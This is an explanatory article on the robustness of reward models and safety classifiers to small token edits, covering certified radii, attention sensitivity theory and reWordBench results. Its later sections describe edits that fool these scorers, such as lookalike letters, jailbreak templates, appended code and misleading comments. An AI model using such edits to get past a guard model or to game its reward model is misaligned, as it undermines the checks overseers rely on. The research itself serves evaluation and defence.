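# Smoothness of reward models and safety classifiers over small token edits

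## What smoothness over token edits means

A scorer, meaning a model that turns a text into a number, is smooth if a small change to the text produces only a small change in the number. AI developers rely on two kinds of scorer. A reward model rates responses to prompts, and developers use its ratings to train a language model. A safety classifier, also called a guard model, estimates whether a prompt or response is harmful, and the system around it blocks texts that score above a threshold. If changing a few words can change the score a lot, training may reward a language model for irrelevant phrasing, and a harmful request may get past the classifier once someone adds a few words to it.

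### Reward models

Developers usually make a reward model out of an existing language model. In the standard design, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, they attach a small linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token of the text into a single number. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads text.) They then train the model on preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person or another AI system preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the scores to these choices. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$,

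$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, averaged over the pairs, which pushes the rewards of chosen responses above those of rejected ones. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes this as the typical objective today.

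The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change any prediction, so a reward of 3.1 has no meaning on its own. When the rewards of two responses differ by 2.0, the model predicts that the higher-reward response is preferred about 88% of the time.

Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes high-scoring responses more likely. *VerifyBench* (2025) describes two simpler uses. In best-of-N selection, a system samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, developers keep only the highest-scoring responses for further training.

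### Safety classifiers

Many guard models are also language models underneath. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a platform for filtering the inputs and outputs of language models, gives a simple recipe. The guard model's first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the raw scores for those two tokens, their logits $z$, yield a probability:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}.$$

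The system flags the text if $p_{\text{unsafe}} \geq \tau$, where the operator chooses the threshold $\tau$. The formula for $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ has the same form as Bradley-Terry, a sigmoid of a difference, but both numbers come from one text instead of two. Some guard models output only a written label and no usable probability, so an outsider can see whether an edit changed the decision but not how close it came to doing so.

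The guard model in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) estimates, at every token of a response, the probability that the response so far is unsafe. A rule that flags the response on any single high value would flag isolated spikes, but one that requires a long run of high values can never catch a short harmful response. Whichever rule the designers choose, the response stays classified as unsafe once the rule has flagged it. Bounding the verdict therefore requires more than bounding how far one of these probabilities can move.

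Ranking texts well also doesn't guarantee good decisions at a fixed threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that, of the models it compared, the guard model Qwen3Guard had the best average score for ranking unsafe examples above safe ones. But at a fixed threshold, its overall F1 (a score that accounts for both missed harmful texts and false alarms) was 82.75, lower than the 84.91 of the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard.

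### Counting edits

A text is a sequence $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Because nothing lies halfway between two tokens, a text can't change by an arbitrarily small amount, as an image can when every pixel becomes very slightly brighter. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) points out that the usual mathematics of smoothness, which measures distance between vectors of real numbers, does not directly apply to text for this reason. The natural replacement is to measure the distance between two texts by counting the token edits needed to turn one into the other.

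The simplest count is the substitution distance, which compares two sequences of equal length position by position:

$$\|x - x'\|_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[x_i \neq x'_i].$$

*Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) uses this distance and lets any token replace any other, with no list of permitted synonyms. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a text of 100 tokens has about 5 million neighbours at substitution distance one and about 12 trillion at distance two, so nobody can check a scorer on every neighbour beyond about one edit.

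Edit distance also allows insertions and deletions. It is the smallest number of single-token operations that turn one text into another. As *RS-Del* (2023) makes explicit, it depends on which operations are allowed, and when all three are, it is called Levenshtein distance. Edit distance and substitution distance can differ greatly. If we insert one token at the start of a 100-token text and delete the last one, the edit distance is at most two, but every remaining token has shifted by one place, so the substitution distance may be 100. A guarantee that covers five substitutions may therefore not cover one added word.

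What a guarantee covers also depends on the unit in which edits are counted. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, count characters. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, count tokens, and warn that even an extra space can make the tokenizer split a text into quite different tokens. One typing error may therefore change several tokens, so a guarantee for one token edit does not necessarily cover it.

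Much of the safety literature looks at a narrower kind of change, the appended suffix. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, write it as $P + \alpha$, a prompt $P$ followed by extra tokens $\alpha$. They also consider a block inserted in the middle, $P_1 + \alpha + P_2$, and single tokens inserted anywhere. A 20-token suffix leaves the original prompt intact, although it lies at edit distance 20 and may be longer than the prompt itself. Such suffixes are a tiny fraction of all changes within 20 edits, most of which destroy some of the original, and a guarantee for suffixes is correspondingly weaker than one for edits in general.

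### Sensitivity, margin and certified radius

Let $f$ be a scorer and $d$ one of these distances. The local sensitivity of $f$ at a text $x$, for a budget of $k$ edits, is the furthest the score can move from where it stands:

$$S_k(x) = \max_{d(x,x') \leq k} |f(x') - f(x)|.$$

The worst-case edit is the one within the budget that moves the score most in the harmful direction. The Lipschitz constant describes the scorer as a whole. It is the largest change in score per edit, over all pairs of texts:

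$$L = \max_{x \neq x'} \frac{|f(x) - f(x')|}{d(x,x')}.$$

Any change of $k$ edits is a chain of $k$ single edits, so $L$ is the largest change in score that one edit can cause in any text, and $k$ edits can never move the score by more than $kL$. Even if no single edit to one particular text moves its score by more than 0.5, two edits could move it by more than 1, because the second edit starts from a different text, which may be far more sensitive.

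A classifier's constant is never above 1, because its probability lies between 0 and 1 and two different texts are at least one edit apart. A finite constant is therefore informative only if it is small compared with the margin, which is how far the score lies from the point where the decision changes. For a classifier and a flagged text, the margin is $f(x) - \tau$. For a reward model, it is the gap between the scores of two responses, $m = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$.

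A certificate is a proof that no edit within a stated set changes the decision on a given input, and the certified radius is the largest number of edits that it covers. Dividing the margin by the constant gives one immediately. For a classifier that flags at $\tau$ or above, the radius is

$$R(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{f(x) - \tau}{L} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In practice nobody knows $L$ exactly. An upper bound on it gives a radius that is too small but still valid. An estimate from sampled edits tends to come out too low, and a radius computed from it proves nothing.

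Suppose that no single edit to any text changes a reward model's score by more than 0.5, and that response A scores 2.0 above response B. If only B is edited, three edits can raise its score by at most 1.5, so A still leads by at least 0.5. A fourth edit could produce a tie, which would no longer be a preference for A, so the certified radius is three. (Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide the gap by the maximum change per edit and round down, which would give four here; the two answers differ only when the division is exact.) If both responses may change, one edit to each can lower A by 0.5 and raise B by 0.5, leaving a gap of at least 1.0. Two edits to each could close the gap completely, so the guarantee covers only one edit to each. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted preference for A starts at 88% and could fall to 62% after three edits to B, or to 73% after one edit to each.

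Each edit to the prompt counts twice, because both rewards depend on the prompt. One such edit can move the two rewards in opposite directions, reducing the margin by as much as one edit to each response could. With $k_A$, $k_B$ and $k_x$ edits to A, to B and to the prompt, the preference cannot flip if $L(k_A + k_B + 2k_x) < m$.

Multiplying all rewards by ten would multiply the constant and the margin alike and leave the radius unchanged, but other changes of scale can change it. If no edit moves a guard model's logit difference $z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$ by more than 0.4, then no edit moves the probability by more than 0.1, because the sigmoid has a slope of at most one quarter, as Luo and colleagues show. A text at probability 0.95, with a threshold of 0.5, then has a certified radius of four. Measured in logits, the same text lies 2.94 from the threshold and has a radius of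 seven. The guard model is the same in both cases, but the probability scale loses information near 0 and 1.

### Average and worst case

All these definitions take a maximum. The average change in score can be much smaller. In the 100-token text above, if one of the 5 million possible substitutions changed the reward by 2.0 and the others didn't change it, the average change would be 0.0000004.

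The average has a respectable theory behind it. For functions of zeros and ones, the sensitivity at an input is the number of positions where flipping one bit changes the output, and *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes this as a discrete analogue of smoothness. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, carried the idea over to language. They replaced the count by a variance,

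$$s(f,x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}\big(f(X) \mid X_j = x_j \text{ for all } j \neq i\big),$$

and drew the neighbouring texts $X$ from a language model, so that likely wordings count for more than strange ones. For the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the language model replaced "gorgeous" with other words of praise or mild surprise, the sentiment score never moved, and the measured sensitivity at that word was zero. For "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", it put words such as "bleak" in place of "funny", and the sensitivity at that word was 0.58. The sentiment scores run from −1 to 1, so their variance can be at most 1.

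Hahn and colleagues chose the variance over the full range because they wanted to measure how hard a task is to learn, and a review calling a film boring, witty and seductive is rare. Someone trying to get past a filter can write unlikely sentences, so the zero variance doesn't show that the filter would withstand them.

Choosing edits deliberately makes a measurable difference even when their number and positions are fixed. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compared random token substitutions with substitutions by HotFlip, a method that picks replacements for the damage they do, at the same positions in the same texts. HotFlip did more damage to the predictions of all six language models, both at 5% and at 30% of tokens. These models were text generators, not scorers. HotFlip is also only a search, so the true worst case may be worse. Chen and colleagues explain that a failed attack may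 have missed an edit that works, so robustness measured under attack is an upper limit on true robustness, while a certificate gives a lower limit.

### Stability and correct response

People use "robust" for at least three different properties of a scorer, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Stability under rewording means that the score doesn't change when an edit keeps the meaning. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests for it by transforming both responses in a pair in the same way and checking that the model still ranks them in the same order. It compares the order rather than the scores themselves because a change such as adding quotation marks might reasonably lower both scores a little.

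When an edit turns a good answer into a wrong one, the reward should drop, so a model can also fail by responding too little to a change in meaning. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six language models programming problems with parts of the text missing. With 90% of the prompt removed, the models' code still passed the original tests in 85% of cases, which suggests that they were reproducing a familiar solution and relying little on the request. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats sensitivity to quality and stability under irrelevant changes as separate aims when training reward models. Its training data include pairs that differ in quality, which should receive different scores, and pairs that differ only in irrelevant features, which are labeled "tie".

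A certificate establishes stability under every edit within a budget, whether or not the edit changes the meaning. A scorer that gives every text the same number is perfectly stable under both token edits and rewording, but it is useless. Stability can also conflict with classifying texts correctly. If a harmful text and a harmless one are $k$ edits apart and a classifier gets both right, their certified radii can add up to at most $k - 1$, because otherwise some text between them would have to be classified as both harmful and harmless. Distance in tokens is a poor guide to distance in meaning, so sometimes a single token separates a harmful text from a harmless one, and then both radii must be zero.

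### What each scorer needs

A classifier can get around that limit by giving up accuracy on one side. If it wrongly flags the harmless text as well, the harmful text can have as large a radius as one likes. This is a reasonable trade for many purposes, because a classifier mainly needs harmful texts to stay flagged. Kumar and colleagues certify only that harmful texts stay flagged. They argue that a user has little reason to disguise a safe prompt as a harmful one and be refused, and they use ordinary testing to check that not too many safe prompts get flagged. The argument seems sound when the person writing the text wants it to get through, but it is weaker when someone else can add words to that person's text. A one-sided certificate also means little without the false alarm rate, since a classifier that flags everything would get a perfect certificate.

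A reward model has no such safe side, because its scores are used to compare responses. An edit can reverse the comparison by raising the worse response's score or lowering the better one's, and training then rewards the wrong text. Lowering every score would not help, because only the differences matter. The guarantee therefore has to limit how far both responses' scores can move, up or down, which is why the radius in the example fell from three edits to one. Best-of-N selection applies the same condition to all N candidates. With a constant of 0.5, one edit to every candidate could lower the top score by up to 0.5 and raise the runner-up's by up to 0.5, so the top response is sure to stay first only if it leads by more than 1.0.

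Even a guaranteed ranking might not be enough for reinforcement learning, where training depends on the size of rewards as well as their order. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether reward models pick the right response, found that accuracy strongly predicted how well a reward model works in best-of-N selection. For RLHF, it found that accuracy was necessary, but much of the outcome depended on the training setup.

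## Why changing one token can move a transformer's score a long way

Nearly all current reward models and guard models are transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and revises these vectors layer by layer. The score usually comes from the last token's vector. Substituting one token therefore changes only one vector at first, and how far the score moves depends on how the layers transform that change.

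### From text to score

A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, and the tokenizer splits anything rarer into fragments. If "dangerous" is a single token, the misspelling "dangeruos" probably isn't, and the tokenizer might split it into four. Swapping two letters would then amount to one substitution and three insertions, which would shift every later token by three positions.

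The next step is to turn tokens into vectors. In the model that Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, analyse, each token has a learned vector, its embedding $e(x_i)$, to which the transformer adds a vector $p_i$ for the position:

$$y_i^{(0)} = e(x_i) + p_i.$$

A substitution changes one of these sums, while an insertion also changes the sums at all later positions. (Many newer models encode the distances between tokens instead, and then an insertion changes only the distances that span it.)

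A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has only 50,000 embeddings, so every substitution moves the input by at least the distance between the two closest embeddings. The typical distance may be large. *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) scales every embedding to length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries. For BERT-Base, an early language model with $d = 768$, that length is about 28, and two embeddings at right angles would be about 39 apart. Derivatives describe only very small movements, so the derivative at the original text can be close to zero even if the score changes completely on the way to the new embedding. Bounding the effect of a substitution requires a bound on the derivative along the whole line between the two embeddings.

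Each layer then has two blocks. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both blocks add their result to the vector that came in, an arrangement known as a residual connection. Layer normalization rescales the vectors:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(y) = \frac{y - \mathrm{mean}(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(y) + \varepsilon}},$$

where $\sigma^2(y)$ is the variance of the entries of $y$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. However large $y$ is, the result has a length of at most $\sqrt{d}$. But if the entries of $y$ are nearly equal, the denominator is tiny and small differences become large ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, a common setting, layer normalization can magnify a change up to 316 times.

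After the last layer, $L$, the score is $v_{\text{out}} \cdot y_n^{(L)}$, a weighted sum of the entries of the last token's vector. In most language models each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token can draw on the whole text. If its vector changes by $\Delta$, the score changes by at most the length of $v_{\text{out}}$ times the length of $\Delta$. Anyone with the weights can compute the length of $v_{\text{out}}$, but it is harder to bound the length of $\Delta$.

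### What attention does with a changed token

Attention is the only place where a change at one position can reach another. For position $i$, an attention head (each layer has several) computes

$$f_i(X) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} P_{ij} V x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(Q x_i) \cdot (K x_j)}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Here the $x_j$ are the incoming vectors, $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned matrices, and $k$ is the number of entries in $Q x_i$. The weights $P_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the vectors $V x_j$. Replacing token $j$ changes both $V x_j$ and its weight $P_{ij}$.

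If all 100 tokens of a text have the same attention score, each has a weight of 1%, and any one token's contribution has little effect. But the weights depend exponentially on the scores. A replacement that raises one token's score by 5 raises its weight from 1% to 60%, and an increase of 10 raises the weight to more than 99%.

Bombari and Mondelli show that such a replacement is always possible in a simplified setting. They define a layer's word sensitivity as the largest relative change in its output when one embedding moves by at most $\sqrt{d}$. In a fully connected layer with random weights, which has no attention, word sensitivity shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the text length $n$ grows. In a random attention layer, it stays above a fixed fraction at any length if $d is large enough compared with $n$. The proof uses a change to one token that makes a fixed share of the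 other tokens put almost all their attention on it. Trained weights might behave differently, and the proof allows the embedding to move to any vector within reach, even one that matches no real token.

They also regard high sensitivity as an advantage. They showed Llama 2, a language model from Meta, a hostile film review and asked it to reply "Yes" if the review was positive. It answered "No". When they changed "positive" to "negative" in the instruction, it correctly answered "Yes". They also prove that models built on random fully connected layers can't learn to distinguish two texts that differ in a single word. A safety classifier with that limitation would be smooth, but it would miss requests that are harmful because of one word.

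Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if the input vectors can be arbitrarily large, where distance is the ordinary distance between vectors and not the number of edits. To see why, suppose each token is a single number, three tokens have the values $x$, $-M$ and $M$, and the attention score of two tokens is their product. At $x = 0$, the first token gives equal weight to all three, so its output is their average, 0. The derivative of this output with respect to $x$ is the variance of the three numbers plus 1/3, or $(2M^2 + 1)/3$, which grows without limit as $M$ does. If $M = 10$, moving $x$ from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to 5.8. If $M = 100$, the same step moves it to almost 100, because the other two tokens are so far apart that a slight shift in $x$ moves nearly all the weight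 to one of them.

Real scorers don't meet the condition. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, point out that the inputs to a transformer come from a finite set and are therefore bounded, and layer normalization keeps the vectors bounded inside the network too. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out what remains in that case. If no input vector is longer than $R$, the Lipschitz constant of one head is at most

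$$\sqrt{3}\,\|V\| \sqrt{\|A\|^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n}, \qquad A = \frac{K^\top Q}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. With $R$ and the weights fixed, this grows like $\sqrt{n}$. They also prove that the worst case really does grow at this rate until $n$ becomes enormous, which for the models they checked means somewhere beyond $10^{86}$ tokens. The growth comes from texts in which one token holds the attention of a fixed share of the others. Moving that token moves all their outputs together, and $n$ equal movements add up to a total distance proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. A scorer reads only one position at the end, so the $\sqrt{n}$ exaggerates what a single layer does to the score, although later layers can gather up the movements at the other positions.

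On ordinary text the growth was slower. Castin and colleagues took passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news stories, and measured the most that attention can stretch a very small change to each passage's input vectors. In BERT, and in a version of the language model GPT-2 with random weights, this stretch grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$. At that rate, it is about 3 times as large for a text 100 times as long, compared with 10 times under $\sqrt{n}$. This measured trend isn't guaranteed to hold. If all the input vectors are identical, the stretch needn't grow with length at all, while in the trained GPT-2 it could grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$, apparently because longer inputs also had larger vectors.

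*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) measured how changing one token in a text, for example "greatest" to "best", affected the internal vectors of Google's Gemma 7B. The change had a much smaller effect with the usual start marker at the beginning of the text than without it. Attention heads can put most of their weight on that marker and so do almost nothing, which limits how much the layers mix the other tokens. The experiment didn't measure scores, but it suggests that trained models can keep the effects of an edit well below what attention would allow.

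### Multiplying bounds over many layers

The obvious way to bound a whole scorer is to bound each block and combine the results. When one function follows another, their Lipschitz constants multiply, and a residual connection, as Luo and colleagues show, has a constant of at most 1 plus that of the block inside it. Llama 7B has 32 layers with two blocks each, so a change passes through 64 residual connections. If every block has a constant of 1, each connection can double the change, and the combined bound is

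$$(1 + 1)^{64} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19}.$$

Even if every block had a constant of only 0.1, the bound would be about 450.

These numbers are too large to be useful for a realistic margin. Suppose response A leads response B by 2.0, and an edit to B moves an embedding by one unit. Ignoring layer normalization and the readout, we can prove that A still leads only if the product stays below 2, so each of the 64 connections may enlarge a change by only about 1.1%.

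Attention blocks in trained models are far above 1.1%. Castin and colleagues' measurements imply that $\|A\|R^2$ is at least of the order of 100 for BERT and GPT-2. With that value, 100 tokens and $\|V\| = 1$, their formula gives about 3,500 for a single head. Raising this to the twelfth power, for BERT's 12 layers, gives more than $10^{42}$.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, calculated the full Lipschitz bound for a transformer with 145 million parameters. They had constrained its weights during training to limit the bound, but the bound was still $10^{264}$ when the model matched the accuracy of an ordinary one. Yet on a batch of 393,000 tokens, no internal value that they recorded exceeded 160 in magnitude, so none of those values could differ by more than 320 between any two texts in the batch. They conclude that their bound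 may be loose.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a loose bound when the layers don't all apply their largest stretch to the same change. Suppose one layer multiplies the first entry of a vector by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged. Bombari and Mondelli had the same problem with fully connected networks. Their bound on word sensitivity grows exponentially with depth, but in their numerical estimates, sensitivity fell quickly with text length whether the network had 2, 4 or 8 layers.

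Computing the exact constant would settle the matter, but Kim and colleagues note that this is NP-hard even for networks without attention, so no efficient general method is known. A scorer could satisfy a bound of $10^{264}$ whether its score jumps rarely or often. The bound shows only that multiplying layer by layer won't produce a useful certificate for that network.

### Why most random edits do little

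Another line of theory suggests that transformers are rather smooth. It deals with strings of bits, where each bit is a token and an edit flips one of them. The average sensitivity of a function $f$ is the mean of its sensitivity $s(x,f)$, the number of flips that change the output, over all strings $x$ of length $n$:

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x} s(x,f).$$

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* found that transformers with random weights mostly compute functions with very low average sensitivity, more so than LSTMs, an older kind of network. Hahn and Rofin explain why. They prove that a transformer with high average sensitivity needs either large weights or strong magnification in layer normalization:

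$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Blowup}(x)^2\big] \geq \frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}.$$

$C$ grows with the size of the weights, $H$ is the number of heads, and the blowup is the product of each layer's largest magnification. On long inputs, such magnification requires almost exactly the right weights. A tiny random change to them usually destroys it, so these weights are hard to find by training.

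To test this, they trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. One task was PARITY, which asks whether the number of ones is even, so flipping any bit changes the answer. Small random changes to the weights damaged the PARITY models more as the inputs got longer. For three less sensitive functions, the damage was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew with input length. They also trained transformers on random functions of 10 bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Across all 1,024 strings, the learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals. If scorers generalize in the same way, most random one-token edits should barely change their scores.

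This is consistent with a very bad worst case. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, look at how sensitivity varies from string to string. Their formulas give these values for strings of 101 bits:

| Function | Average sensitivity | Highest sensitivity of any string | Strings that some single flip can change |
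|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY: is the number of ones even? | 101 | 101 | 100% |
| MAJORITY: are there more ones than zeros? | 8.0 | 51 | 16% |
| FIRST: is the first bit a one? | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Transformers struggle with PARITY but learn MAJORITY and FIRST reliably at moderate lengths. In a random string of 101 bits, a random flip changes the majority only 8% of the time. But in the 16% of strings where the counts of ones and zeros differ by one, about half of all flips change it. FIRST would be worse as a safety classifier. Only one of the 101 possible flips changes its output, so it would look very stable under random testing. But every string has such a flip, so no string has a certified radius above zero.

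Even a lower average sensitivity doesn't limit the worst case. A function that outputs 1 only for the string of 101 ones has an average sensitivity of about $10^{-28}$, but flipping any one bit of that string changes the output.

Kövér and colleagues also show that with $\varepsilon > 0$ in layer normalization, as in practice, the influence of one bit on the last vector shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$ for every string. In a long enough text, the other tokens together outweigh even a token with a large lead in attention score. The lead of 10 that gave a token more than 99% of the weight among 100 tokens gives it 2% among a million. But the constant in front of $1/n$ includes the factor $(1 + 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})^{2L}$. For 12 layers and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, that is about $10^{60}$, so the bound is too loose to be useful for any text that anyone could write. The bound doesn't contradict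 Bombari and Mondelli's result, because theirs requires the embeddings to grow along with the text.

Hahn and Rofin's theorems are likewise about very long inputs, and about transformers in which every token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. They also apply only to functions that a transformer computes in one pass. PARITY becomes easy when the transformer writes the running answer after each bit, because no single step is very sensitive. A guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict could similarly compute a highly sensitive function.

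Average sensitivity also gives every string equal weight, but a language model in training produces more and more of whatever its reward model scores highly. It may therefore reach the sensitive texts far more often than the average suggests, as may someone trying to get past a filter.

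## How scores change under rewording, typing errors and changed formatting

If real scorers resemble the small transformers in Hahn and Rofin's experiments, an edit not chosen for its effect on the score should usually change the score little. Several research groups have tested this on reward models and guard models by rewording texts, adding typing errors or changing the layout, and then scoring the texts again. Most of these edits change far more than a few tokens, so a large change in score doesn't by itself mean that single tokens matter much. But a small change in score after a large edit is good evidence that the scorer is stable on ordinary text.

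### Rankings after 28 kinds of edit

The broadest test is reWordBench, by Wu and colleagues. Its texts come from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Wu and colleagues altered these texts in 28 ways and counted how often ten reward models still picked the better response. The models came from the top of RewardBench's leaderboard in December 2024. Seven are "classifier" models, which give each response a score. The other three are language models that read both responses together and name the better one.

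Nine of the edits follow fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text or adding a random web address. Ten imitate everyday noise with typing errors, paraphrases, and mistakes from converting text to speech and back. The remaining nine are specific to code, mathematics, or requests that a model should refuse.

The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of three of the models ranked correctly before and after seven of the edits. Guessing would give 50%. The starting figures vary between rows because some edits apply only to some of the pairs.

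| Edit | Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | Skywork-Reward, 27 billion | Skywork-Critic, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 91 → 92 | 79 → 77 | 95 → 95 |
| One random word deleted | 91 → 89 | 83 → 79 | 92 → 90 |
| A neighbouring key hit by mistake in 30% of words | 91 → 87 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes | 90 → 59 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
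| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
| The other response's code appended | 93 → 15 | 80 → 49 | 99 → 49 |

The size of an edit doesn't reliably predict how much it lowers accuracy. The quotation marks changed no model's accuracy by more than 4 points. The lookalike letters had a far larger effect, although a person can't see the difference. A Cyrillic "е" looks like a Latin "e" but has a different character code, so the tokenizer presumably breaks familiar words into fragments that rarely appeared together in the model's training data.

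Even with typing errors in 30% of words, or about 30 words in a 100-word text, nine of the ten models moved by 8 points or less. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model lost 17. The reWordBench test closest to an edit of a few tokens deletes one random word from the prompt and one from each response, and no model lost more than 4 points on it. This fits the theory that most small random edits have little effect.

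A few tokens can greatly affect a score when the training data have misleadingly linked them to quality. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from above 95% to 73%. Accuracy changes for the nine other models ranged from a 1-point gain to a 19-point loss. The rewards of correct solutions fell and those of wrong ones rose, which suggests that the models had partly learned to recognize the format instead of the right answer.

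The edits to code lowered ranking accuracy the most. Every program in the Python pairs ends in a return statement, so code added after it never runs. Wu and colleagues appended the wrong program to the right one and vice versa, which changes neither program's behaviour. The smaller Skywork model then ranked only 15% of the pairs correctly, far worse than guessing. Its accuracy also fell from 93% to 22% when each line of the right program carried the comment "bad" and each line of the wrong one the comment "good". When both programs carried the comment "bad", its accuracy stayed at 93%, so the drop came from labelling the wrong program as better, not from adding comments.

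Wu and colleagues designed some of these edits to mislead, but didn't fit them to any particular model. They also wrapped harmful requests in four published jailbreak templates, texts meant to talk a language model out of refusing, which weren't fitted to a particular model either. A reward model should still score the refusal higher. One 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 91% to 8% under one template, while the smaller Skywork model's accuracy changed by at most 4 points under any of them.

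Because the models differ this much, the best one on the original texts is often not the best on the altered ones. Among the seven classifier models, 18 of the 28 edits changed which model scored highest. Some of these changes were between models with nearly equal scores. When Wu and colleagues appended a made-up Twitter handle, the top model fell from 92% to 90%, below a model that stayed at 91%. The differences in stability are more informative, and larger models were not consistently more stable. The 27-billion-parameter model's score fell more under typing errors than that of a 3-billion-parameter model. *HARVE* (2026) used a different test, in which eight reward models compared good responses with "hacked" ones. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller models on most kinds of pair.

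There is little doubt that most of the templates preserve the prompt's meaning. But two of them put the prompt into a letter-shift cipher, which preserves the meaning only for a reader who can decode it, and accuracy on these two fell by 5 to 73 points. For translation into Spanish and back, the speech round trip and word deletion, Wu and colleagues required the edited text to have a similarity to the original of at least 0.7, as measured by a sentence encoder, a neural network that compares texts. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, wrote the paraphrases under instructions to keep the meaning exactly, and the researchers checked a small number by hand.

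These checks miss some changes in meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the speech round trip turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark". A paraphrase could also narrow the gap between two responses by tidying up the worse one. Some of the 8 to 16 point loss under paraphrase may therefore be justified by real changes in the text. That explanation doesn't apply to the lookalike letters or the swapped formats, which change nothing that matters to a reader.

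### Scores that move while rankings hold

reWordBench tests rankings because some edits, such as added quotation marks, may deserve a small penalty. If an edit changes the better response's score by $\delta_w$ and the worse one's by $\delta_l$, the margin goes from $m$ to

$$m' = m + \delta_w - \delta_l,$$

so a penalty that applies equally to both responses cancels out.

In reinforcement learning, a shift in score caused by an edit may not cancel out. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, and only one of them might use quotation marks. If the marks lower its score by 3, that response drops by 3 relative to the others. Wu and colleagues also found that some edits changed the raw rewards drastically while hardly affecting accuracy. They warn that this could make reinforcement learning unstable, and treat their accuracy figures as a lower bound on the effect.

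Accuracy can also hide changes in the ranking. If an edit reverses 5% of pairs from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. The accuracy of one of the classifier models, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, rose from 71% to 83% when the researchers appended empty phrases such as "and true is true" to the texts. At least 12% of its preferences must have changed, but this counts as an improvement on reWordBench.

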